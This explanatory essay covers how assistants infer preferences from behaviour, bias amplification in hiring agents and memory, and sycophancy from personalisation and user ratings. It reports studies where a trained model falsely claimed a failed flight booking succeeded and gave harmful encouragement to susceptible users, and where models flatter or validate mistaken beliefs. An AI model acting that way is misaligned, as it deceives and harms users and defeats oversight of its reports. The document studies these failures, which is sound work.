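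### What a choice reveals

Researchers often model such choices with

$$P(a) \propto e^{\beta u(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the chance that the user picks option $a$, $u(a)$ is how much the user values it, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks what they value. If $\beta$ is 0, the user chooses at random. If $\beta$ is very large, the user almost always picks the best option. Only the product of $\beta$ and $u$ affects the choices, so we can set $\beta$ to 1. For two options, the model then gives

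$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = u(A) - u(B).$$

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A. Here it is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = \ln 4$, or about 1.39, so under the model, the manager values A more than B.

The model allows for random slips, which tend to cancel out over many choices, but not for a habit that always pushes the same way. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that repeated mistakes of this kind distort the estimate. If coming first adds 2 to a draft's log-odds, the part that reflects the manager's preference is 1.39 − 2, or about −0.61. Without the order effect, the manager would pick A only 35% of the time, so the manager actually prefers chatty updates and the assistant has learned the opposite.

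| Explanation | Picks A when A comes first | Picks A when B comes first | Picks A with no order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes A and ignores the order | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Likes B but tends to take the first draft | 80% | 7% | 35% |

If the assistant always puts A first, the two explanations fit equally well no matter how many choices the user makes. If it sometimes puts B first, about ten choices made in that order would probably be enough to tell them apart.

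That experiment would show that the order of the drafts affects the manager's choices, but not that this is a mistake. If the assistant usually puts its better draft first, choosing the first one is a sensible way to save time, and the manager may want to keep doing it. Someone still has to decide whether the effect is an error or part of what the manager wants.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility argument

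Armstrong and Mindermann show that this problem is general. They model a person as a reward function $R$, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skill, haste and bias. An explanation $(p, R)$ fits the person's behaviour $\pi$ when $p(R) = \pi$.

They assume that the observer already knows $\pi$ completely, including what the manager would do with the drafts in either order, so more observations can't help. Even so, for any reward function, some planner would produce exactly the observed behaviour. Three of the explanations that always fit the behaviour are absurd.

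| What the manager wants | How the manager chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Behaves this way regardless of what is valuable |
| Exactly what the manager does | Always takes the best action |
| The opposite of what the manager does | Always takes the worst action |

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the absurd explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the absurd ones do very well by this measure because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. A realistic explanation also has to specify details such as how much haste affects the manager on Fridays.

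Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't even distinguish a person's wishes from their opposite. If both parts of the realistic explanation are reversed, the manager wants the opposite of everything and is bad at getting it in exactly the corresponding way. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer or shorter.

The argument assumes a programming language that can express these reversals briefly, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. Even so, the reversal alone shows that behaviour and simplicity together don't determine what someone wants.

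### How people get around the problem

People constantly judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share what they call normative assumptions, which don't come from observation. They consider their result "no reason for despair" and hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will determine the rest.

Modest assumptions can greatly help the assistant work out what the manager wants. If it assumes that people rarely aim for the worst outcome, it can discard the explanation in which the manager wants the opposite of everything. If it also assumes that nobody cares about the order of two drafts for its own sake, the experiment in which B comes first is enough to show which style the manager likes. A language model has probably learned many assumptions like these from human writing, but some are contested. Armstrong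 and Mindermann cite research in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument.

The assistant could also ask the manager for a reason. An answer such as "It was at the top" would be very informative. But the answer is also behaviour that the assistant has to interpret, so it must assume that the manager is honest and knows the real reason. That assumption is fair for a staff update but weaker for prejudice, because people don't always notice their own biases.

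Another approach is to give more weight to what people choose after thinking carefully. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) argue that many algorithms predict something other than what their designers want. A recommender predicts clicks, although people sometimes click without thinking, and a program trained on radiologists' decisions predicts their diagnoses in the moment rather than the judgments they would reach on reflection.

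Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, see a dilemma in existing policy. Leaving people's choices alone respects their differences but does little about their mistakes, while nudging everyone in one direction corrects mistakes but largely ignores the differences. They suggest that an algorithm acting as a "thought partner" might help each person move towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which their particular judgments and general principles fit together. For example, the assistant could show the manager which updates they had chosen and ask whether they really want them all to be formal. The manager's answer might still depend on how the assistant phrased the question.

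### When a system exploits the bias

An assistant that mistakes a habit for a value may encourage the habit. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that AI systems trained on behaviour could mistake irrationalities for values and optimise for them. They also argue that an AI that has learned people's irrationalities is more dangerous than one that has learned their values. A system that has learned only people's values has to offer them something they value to influence them, whereas one that has learned only their irrationalities can exploit these without giving anything in return.

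They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender that chooses one of 1,000 videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that work on irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2},$$

where $\Delta_R$ measures how far the video is from the user's preferences and $\Delta_p$ how far it is from the user's weaknesses. The user's benefit is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$, which depends only on preferences. Zero represents doing something else with the time.

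A recommender that had full information about the user and aimed to maximise completed videos got the user to finish a video about 77% of the time, but the user's average benefit was about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best had a completion rate of only 46%, with an average benefit of about +3. Two other recommenders, one starting with information about only the user's preferences and the other about only the user's weaknesses, got as many completed videos as each other. The one that started with the preferences did less harm at first, but as both learned more, the user's average benefit moved towards −2.4 in both cases.

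Gorman and Armstrong chose the simulation's formulas, so these numbers don't measure how much harm real recommenders do. The simulation also suggests that a recommender's goal matters at least as much as its information about users, since the one that helped users also had complete information about them.

In the example with the drafts, the assistant has to estimate the order effect to learn that the manager prefers B. A shopping assistant could use the same kind of estimate to put the most profitable product first. Gorman and Armstrong would avoid this risk by having AI learn values directly, instead of learning biases and then inferring values from behaviour. That requires people to tell the system which of their tendencies are values, and they don't always know.

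### Prejudice in hurried choices

The manager may regret choosing a staff update in a hurry, but the choice does little harm to anyone else. Hurried choices about people can reflect prejudice, and algorithms can make that prejudice worse.

Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, asked 981 people to choose four films from a list in which each film was recommended by a stranger. The researchers randomly assigned each stranger a name that suggested a race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, while others had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds. People were more likely to choose a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points among those with 15 minutes and 3.1 points among those with five.

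The researchers then trained one ranking program on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first placed films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, and the second about one place higher.

In a second experiment, the choices of 753 white men showed no statistically significant preference for their own group, and rushing them didn't appear to increase it. Yet the programs trained on these choices favoured the men's own group, by 3.3 places when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 when trained on unhurried ones.

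Agan and colleagues explain how a program can magnify a bias too small to detect in the choices themselves. Choices vary for many reasons that the program can't observe. Its predictions average these out, so the difference between groups accounts for a larger share of the variation that remains. Suppose the manager shortlists 22 of every 100 applicants from one group and 20 of every 100 equally qualified applicants from another. A program that ranks equally qualified people by their predicted chance of being shortlisted will put everyone in the first group ahead of everyone in the second. A manager who can interview only a few people might then see nobody from the second group.

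The researchers found a similar pattern on Facebook. Among 662 American users, the News Feed ranked posts by friends of the user's own race higher, even after the researchers accounted for how much users said they wanted to see each post. They detected no bias in Facebook's suggestions of new friends, a choice that people make more carefully. They found the same pattern in India with Hindus and Muslims. The two Facebook algorithms differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence about haste than the first film experiment. Both algorithms also learn from many people's behaviour, not from one user's teaching.

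If haste adds prejudice, an assistant should learn less from a quick click than from a considered correction. This assumes that slower choices are closer to what people want, but careful choices can be prejudiced too, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know someone's "true" preferences for certain.

### What an assistant learns from rejected applicants

Suppose a manager removes two applicants from the assistant's shortlist, one because they can't use the software the job requires and the other because they want a different salary. Both also took several years off work. The manager doesn't explain the removals, and the system stores "User prefers candidates without career breaks". The assistant then applies this rule to the remaining applications and to every later vacancy. Because women take more time off to look after children, the rule will probably reject more women,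 although it doesn't mention gender.

In this case the manager wasn't prejudiced, and the assistant invented the rule. If the manager had rejected both people because of a prejudice against parents, the assistant would have received the same two rejections.

In the closest experiment, *From Personalization to Prejudice*, Gharat, Agrawal and Patro (2025) built a recruitment agent that used records of recruiters' past choices to find and rank candidates. They simulated 1,000 recruiters, with an average of ten job postings each. For each posting, a program chose one of four to ten candidates, based partly on how relevant each candidate's biography was and partly on the share of men and women in that profession.

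The agent searched for 20 candidates, and GPT-4.1 then reordered them to suit the recruiter. The researchers measured the share of a reader's attention that men would get, giving more weight to places near the top. The table shows this share before and after the reordering.

| How the agent worked | Recruiter had chosen men | Recruiter had chosen women |
|---|---|---|
| Search returned ten men and ten women | 53% → 58% | 52% → 40% |
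| Memory shaped every step | 61% → 69% | 26% → 21% |
| Explicit gender cues removed | 55% → 56% | 39% → 40% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret because both groups of recruiters started with nearly the same balance. In the other rows, some of the initial difference reflects the jobs. Recruiters who had chosen men more often hired in professions with many men, and even a search without memory gave men 83% of the attention for these recruiters and 61% for the others. Gharat and colleagues didn't have GPT-4.1 reorder the same candidates without memory, so the table can't show exactly how much of the shift came from the recruiter's record.

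None of these recruiters had stated a preference for men or women, but 60.5% of the search instructions the agent wrote mentioned one. The agent had made the mistake in the choice model, treating a pattern in past decisions as something the recruiter wanted.

Removing explicit gender cues nearly eliminated the average shift during reordering, although the biographies still contained gendered words such as "actress" and "husband". The researchers also counted how often candidates ranked below less relevant candidates of the other gender. After reordering, this unfairness increased in 57% of cases with the explicit cues removed, compared with 77% when memory shaped every step.

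Personalisation also made the suggested candidates more similar to the ones each recruiter had chosen before, raising the similarity score from 0.41 to 0.52. Gharat and colleagues count this as a benefit. But a prejudiced recruiter's past choices reflect the prejudice, so an agent can improve this score by copying it.

A model may need very little evidence to generalise about a group. SocialTalent's *AI Doesn't Just Inherit Hiring Bias, It Invents New Ones* describes a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which a language model gave job advice in an invented city. After one member of a group called the Aima failed in medicine, the model began steering other Aima applicants towards lower-status work. According to Tech Brew, newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted groups into different kinds of jobs even more than older models did. The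 models learned from outcomes rather than from a manager's corrections, but two unexplained rejections could have a similar effect.

### Prejudiced remarks in memory

Users can also pass on prejudice in conversations that have nothing to do with hiring. In *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who asked an assistant 100 exam-style questions. A language model rewrote up to 30% of these questions to include a prejudice, for instance by blaming a group for a setback at work. Each rewritten question was still legitimate, and the prejudice appeared only as background.

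At regular intervals, the researchers tested the assistant on decisions such as predicting a salary. The people in each scenario differed in only one trait, such as race, age or disability. The researchers measured bias as the standard deviation of the groups' average scores, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The results depended heavily on the model. With the highest rate of prejudiced remarks, this measure rose over 80 questions by 5.65 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the memory system Mem0, and by 1.72 with another, Letta. It rose by between 0.23 and 2.43 points for Claude Haiku 3, an old model, and hardly changed for GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The measure shows how far apart the groups were but not which ones the assistant favoured, and it also rises if a model overcompensates for prejudice.

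Ma and colleagues also tested whether remarks about one trait affected decisions about others. They counted any increase in bias, however small, and found one in about 70% of these combinations, but random variation alone could produce increases in about half. Remarks about age often reduced the other biases.

Bias grew 43% to 55% less when a second model, DeepSeek-V3.1, labelled memories that seemed prejudiced. Using a much smaller model helped little and sometimes made matters worse. A general instruction to be neutral was also less effective, partly because the assistant overcompensated. *Memories That Discriminate* proposes adding fairness instructions while a hiring agent works, so that the instructions can fit the task.

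There is little direct evidence on the manager's case, because none of these experiments measured what happened to applicants while real managers corrected an assistant over several weeks. Such a study would also need a comparison assistant that no manager had taught, because models have biases of their own. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of racial bias in CV screening reversed between generations of models. Without the comparison, researchers could blame a manager for a bias that came from a model update, or miss the effect of a manager's teaching because the newer model was fairer.

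### The user's judgment and the applicants' interests

There is a good case for following the manager, who knows the job and the team, and the employer is responsible for the decision. An assistant that overrules the manager relies on its developer's view of what counts as a bias, and Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the developer can't infer this view from behaviour alone. Applicants also might not get a fairer hearing without AI. In *Let's Get You Hired*, a 2025 study of job seekers, a significant number of participants worried more about bias in human recruiters than in AI systems.

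This case is strongest when the user is the one harmed by a mistake. If the manager accepts the first draft out of habit, the manager gets a slightly worse staff update. If the assistant learns to reject people with career breaks, it harms the applicants, who have no part in teaching it and can't correct what it has learned. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that an agent may carry a guess about someone, such as "complained before", into every later interaction. The agent then treats the guess as a fact, but the guess appears in no official record, so a request to correct those records won't change it.

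A prejudiced manager could reject the same people without an assistant, but a person reading forty applications sometimes makes an exception, perhaps for an unusually good cover letter. An assistant can apply the rule every time, and the manager never sees the people it removed. The ranking may also seem more objective than the manager's opinion, since it has what an article from MIT Sloan calls "an aura of neutrality".

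Following the correction may not even respect the manager's wishes. Gorman and Armstrong describe meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be rid of unconscious prejudices. A manager with this wish would want the assistant to point out the pattern. Other managers may decide on reflection that they do want to reject parents. In that case, the assistant's reason to refuse has to come from the applicants' interests and from the law.

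American courts are already considering how far software companies are responsible when their screening tools discriminate. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered a claim by Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression. Mobley says that employers using Workday's screening tools rejected all of his more than 100 applications, including one at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he submitted it.

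Workday argued that Mobley hadn't identified a specific practice to challenge, because by his own account the tools varied with each employer's prejudices. The judge found it plausible that the tools shared a discriminatory element and let the disparate impact claims proceed. Such claims concern practices that disadvantage a protected group, whatever anyone intended. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and noted that employers can't escape liability by delegating hiring to someone else. The order decided only whether the claims could go ahead. As of July 2026, the court hadn't ruled on the facts, according to *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself* (Flanagan, 2026).

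Workday's argument might be stronger if applied to teachable assistants. If each manager's assistant learns its own rules, rejected applicants may find it hard to identify anything the decisions have in common.

It seems reasonable for an assistant to defer to the manager on staff updates but to learn much more cautiously from decisions about applicants. If the manager rejects an applicant without giving a reason, the rejection should affect only that applicant. The assistant should ask for a job-related reason before turning the rejection into a rule. It should refuse to apply a rule that discriminates unlawfully, even if the manager insists.

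A prejudiced manager can give an acceptable reason for rejecting someone, such as a lack of recent experience. One way to test that reason is to change a single detail of the application and keep the rest the same. If the manager accepts a man with a four-year gap and rejects an otherwise identical woman, recent experience isn't the real reason. Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* to measure how much weight a language model gave to different details of freelancers' profiles, and they explain how to run a similar experiment with human recruiters. A single manager's forty applications would rarely contain enough such comparisons by chance, so someone would have to add invented ones.

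## How personalisation and user ratings can produce flattery

Suppose the manager turns down an employee's request to work from home on Fridays and then asks the assistant, "Was I wrong?" The assistant's memory describes the manager as decisive and under pressure from a new boss. Neither detail shows whether the refusal was fair, but the assistant replies that the manager made a sensible decision.

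If the refusal was unfair, this is sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or mirroring a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. What the assistant knows about the manager may push its answer towards what the manager would like to hear. Or the company may have trained the model on users' ratings, and users may have given higher ratings to answers that took their side. Turning memory off can stop the first cause, but the second is in the model's weights, so it affects even people who have never taught the assistant anything.

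### How knowing the user changes advice

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used real conversations to test the effect of personal information. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States asked a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, making about 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts, with and without these conversations in the input. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum whose members had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Each request ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?"

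An answer counted as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o judged the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The rule is lenient, since an answer with even one mild reservation did not count as sycophantic. But the researchers had rewritten the posts in more general terms, which may have removed some of the details that led to the forum's verdict.

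| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's conversations | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The changes are regression estimates in percentage points, so a memory profile took Gemini from about 30% to about 75%. The profile was a model's summary of the user, extracted from the conversations. For three models, it had a much larger effect than the conversations themselves, perhaps because the researchers paired it with an instruction to personalise the answer. The study can't separate the effect of the profile from that of the instruction.

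Some of the increase in sycophancy had nothing to do with the user. When the researchers filled the input with unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. How well the model understood the participant's personality also made no significant difference in the two models they checked.

Political mirroring, by contrast, did not change significantly on average when the model had the participant's conversations in its input. Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT 4.1 Mini explained a policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes, once with the conversations and once without. Participants rated how closely each explanation matched their own views, on a scale from 1 to 4.

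The researchers also had the models guess each participant's politics. When participants judged a guess very accurate, explanations moved towards their views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini, compared with when the model couldn't infer any views. This makes sense because a model needs information about people's politics to slant an explanation of tax policy towards their views, whereas it can tell them they did nothing wrong without any information about them. Political mirroring could therefore grow as an assistant learns more about its user.

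### The right profile or any personal context

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested what happens when a model gets someone else's profile, which Jain and colleagues hadn't done. They used 14 models and invented users, and generated 3,298 messages, each designed to get a model to agree with a particular user's claim. They labelled the claims in advance as invalid, contested or unverifiable. They counted agreement as a failure only if the claim called for a challenge, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic.

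| Text placed before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +7.0 points |
| Another user's profile | Little change |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.5 points |
| A long conversation including personal material, without a profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| The user's own profile, then the technical conversation | +2.4 points |
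| The user's own profile, then the user's personal conversation | +3.5 points |

The user's own profile increased agreement, but someone else's profile had almost no effect. Personal conversation also increased agreement, even when it came from a different user. The profile had the largest effect when it came directly before the message, and a smaller effect when a long conversation separated the two.

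The comparison may exaggerate the role of identity. Each message was tailored to its user, so the matching profile probably contained details that made the claim seem more plausible. If so, some of the models may have mistakenly treated the profile as evidence for the claim, which they would rarely do with a mismatched profile.

All 14 models became more agreeable with the matching profile, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Even without a profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from users who seemed open to it. A manager who snaps at every objection may therefore get fewer objections from an assistant, even one that stores nothing about its users.

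The effect of personalisation can also depend on the assistant's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models and found that personalisation generally increased emotional validation. But when given personal information, models acting as advisers challenged users' assumptions more, while models acting as social peers gave up their own positions more often. The result for advisers is hard to reconcile with the advice study by Jain and colleagues, so personalisation doesn't seem to have a fixed effect on advice.

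### Training a model to win approval

Companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for free, and the ratings come from the people the assistant is supposed to please. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration of how training on such ratings can go wrong. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had it talk to simulated users who rated its answers. They then trained the model to make approved answers more likely and the others less likely, and repeated the process with the updated model.

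Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one task, the model tried to book a flight for a user but got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from travelling, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who wanted encouragement.

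Few real users would reward such advice, so the researchers also ran the therapy task with only 2% of users susceptible to it. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to those users and behaved appropriately with the rest. Training favours this because it earns the most approval. Suppose susceptible users approve only of harmful encouragement and everyone else approves only of good advice. A model that gives everyone good advice gets approval 98% of the time, one that gives everyone harmful encouragement gets it 2% of the time, and one that can tell the groups apart and gives each what it approves of gets it every time.

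The model could tell susceptible users from others by background information that hinted they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The targeting also emerged when the researchers left out the hints of gullibility. In effect, the model had learned to personalise its answers, and the harm appeared only with certain users.

This makes the problem hard to find. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and the differences disappeared when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data could stop the lies in the booking task, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of booking.

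Williams and colleagues chose situations in which they expected trouble and used language models to play all the users, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen in a real product. But it shows that good average ratings can hide serious harm to a few people. The researchers trained one model for everyone and expect the problem to be worse with per-user adapters.

### The GPT-4o update

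In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, it changed the model's general instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version.

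The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new reward signal in training. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the honest answer leads by

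$$0.2(1-w) - 0.4w = 0.2 - 0.6w.$$

Training favours the honest answer as long as $w$ is below one third. Above that, it favours flattery, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher.

Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave the users' reaction more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call". It has since said it would add tests for sycophancy and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release.

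OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed. It reports that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain and colleagues later found a large effect in several models, although they had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't test ChatGPT's. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Among other remedies, it proposes more personalisation to give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. A manager could use that control to ask for blunt criticism, but also to ask for more praise.

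### Whether people reward flattery

The usual explanation is that people prefer flattering answers, so models trained on their preferences learn to flatter. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a formal account in which a bias in how people compare answers is carried into the reward, and training amplifies it.

In practice, the bias towards agreement in people's comparisons looks modest. Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one in three collections of human preferences. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

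Of the three, Chatbot Arena most resembles teaching an assistant, because its users vote on answers in their own conversations. When these users made invalid moral claims, the gap in favour of agreeable answers rose to 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruits people from several countries to study differences in values, the gap was −2.3 points for the same kind of claim. How much ratings reward flattery therefore seems to depend on who the raters are and what they think they are judging.

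Using an AI judge instead of human raters doesn't necessarily prevent flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write scoring rules for values such as empathy and supportiveness. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that avoided correcting the user, even when the user was wrong. A small Llama model trained on 20 such sets of rules agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when the rules favoured the opposite values. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to encourage agreement. Another 20 values, chosen at random, had mixed effects.

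People may dislike disagreement more than they enjoy extra flattery. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly challenged them. It finished with 81.9% accuracy when told to put accuracy before agreement, 59.6% with no special instruction and 8.7% when told to agree as much as possible.

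In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day week with one of these versions. They rated the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version, which had no special instruction. They also found the accuracy-first version less respectful. But the openly sycophantic versions didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. The instructions affected tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed rather than the disagreement itself.

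Real conversations also suggest that people approve of some harmful validation. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed that government agents were following the user. Claude seldom invented the false belief. More often it validated one the user already had, and the user then built on it. Conversations flagged for this and related risks received more thumbs-up ratings than usual, so training on those ratings could reinforce the behaviour.

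Validation can also affect what people do next. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people, one about imaginary conflicts and the other about conflicts from their own lives. Sycophantic answers made people more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Naveed and Fain, by contrast, found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions. This may be because people have less at stake in a short discussion of single-use plastics than in a quarrel with a friend.

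A manager who becomes surer of the decision about Fridays may describe it more confidently next time. The memory system could then record the opinion as settled, even though some of that confidence came from the assistant.

### Adapting without flattering

The result for GPT 5.1 shows that personal information doesn't always make a model more agreeable. But the model was still sometimes sycophantic, since it gave no hint of wrongdoing in 41% of its answers even without context. Jain and colleagues don't identify why it differed, and they caution that other kinds of personalisation might still affect it.

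Some of the problem comes from what memory systems leave out. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, generated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested models on a related question. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the full conversation and 41.2% of the time when given notes from the memory system Mem0. On science questions, the rates were 1.1% and 3.5%.

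Mem0's notes kept the user's opinion but tended to lose the assistant's objections. Whether the assistant had supported or criticised the mistaken moral view made almost no difference, but the rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9% if the user admitted the mistake. The researchers tried three changes to Mem0.

| Version | Switched to the user's answer, moral questions | Switched to the user's answer, science questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
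|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Mem0 | 41.0% | 4.3% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may be mistaken | 26.5% | 2.4% | 72.6% |
| Assistant's messages included in extraction | 20.3% | 2.2% | 75.2% |
| Summary of both sides instead of notes | 12.8% | 1.3% | 75.7% |

Summaries worked best and didn't make the system worse at remembering facts. But they had no way to replace old information, so contradictions would build up. Including the assistant's messages often led Mem0 to record the user's mistake and the assistant's correction as one contradictory opinion held by the user. Similarly, in the audiobook case, a memory system stored the assistant's suggestion as the user's preference.

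A memory can be true and relevant but still have too much influence, so better notes can't fix everything. Ning, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *MemAdapter*, give the example of a user who is a cardiologist. The assistant can reasonably use technical language, but if the user prefers treatment A and the patient's test results favour treatment B, the user's profession is no reason to recommend A. In a small test, adding only accurate and relevant memories reduced accuracy from 96.0% to 77.3%.

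Their system has the model generate different tasks in which a memory might come up and identify what the memory could justify in each. The model then sets limits for the current request, such as allowing the memory to affect vocabulary but not the choice of treatment, and checks its answer against them. The researchers tested this with five memory systems on *PersistBench* (2026), which includes questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's beliefs or identity. The failure rate fell from 77–82% to 51–59%. Four other remedies, including MemGate, left it at 67% or higher.

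More than half of the answers still failed, and the limits sometimes blocked useful personalisation. The share of requests in which GPT-5.6 Sol used personal memories correctly fell by 4 to 9 percentage points with three of the memory systems and rose slightly with the other two. A general instruction to use memory cautiously can reduce correct personalisation more. In *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), such an instruction cut it by 13% to 21%, although it helped models when a memory conflicted with the evidence.

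*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that methods for suppressing sycophancy can also stop a model from changing its answer when the user gives it a good reason. That would be a particular problem for a teachable assistant, which has to accept corrections. If the manager explains that the employee had already agreed to cover the office on Fridays, the assistant should reconsider whether the refusal was fair, but it shouldn't change its answer just because the manager insists.

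## Telling a user's change of mind from text written by someone else

Accepting corrections is harder because some of the text an assistant reads comes from people other than its user. Suppose its memory contains "User wants one-page reports", and it then reads "I want long, detailed reports from now on". There are at least four possible explanations.

| Where the sentence came from | What it means for the stored preference |
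|---|---|
| The manager typed it after getting a new boss | The preference has changed |
| The manager typed it while working on the lawyers' report | Only this kind of report should be longer |
| The manager typed it sarcastically, after yet another ten-page draft | Nothing has changed |
| It was in a document or web page that the assistant read | Nothing has changed, because somebody else wrote it |

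Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) point out in *CAPTURE* that the evidence in that single turn can be identical in all four cases. If the assistant treats every contradiction as preference drift, anyone whose text it reads can change its model of the manager. If it rejects every contradiction that might have come from elsewhere, it stops learning.

### Somebody else's preference

The assistant can get this wrong even if nobody means any harm. If the manager uploads the minutes of a meeting in which a colleague asks for long reports, the memory system may store the colleague's wish as the manager's. In *Is it my preference?*, Bu, Shen and colleagues (2026) found mistakes of this kind in all five memory systems they tested, even when the text correctly identified whose preference it was. They designed the tests to provoke the mistake, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary use.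 Chen and colleagues found that memory systems can also store the assistant's own suggestions as the user's preferences.

Presents can cause similar confusion. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a user buys jasmine tea for a sister's birthday, which is evidence of the sister's taste. Their memory system recorded who the present was for in all ten such cases. But when the users later wanted something for themselves, two agents gave the expected answer only once in 20 attempts. The test was probably too strict, because the users had also mentioned liking these things themselves.

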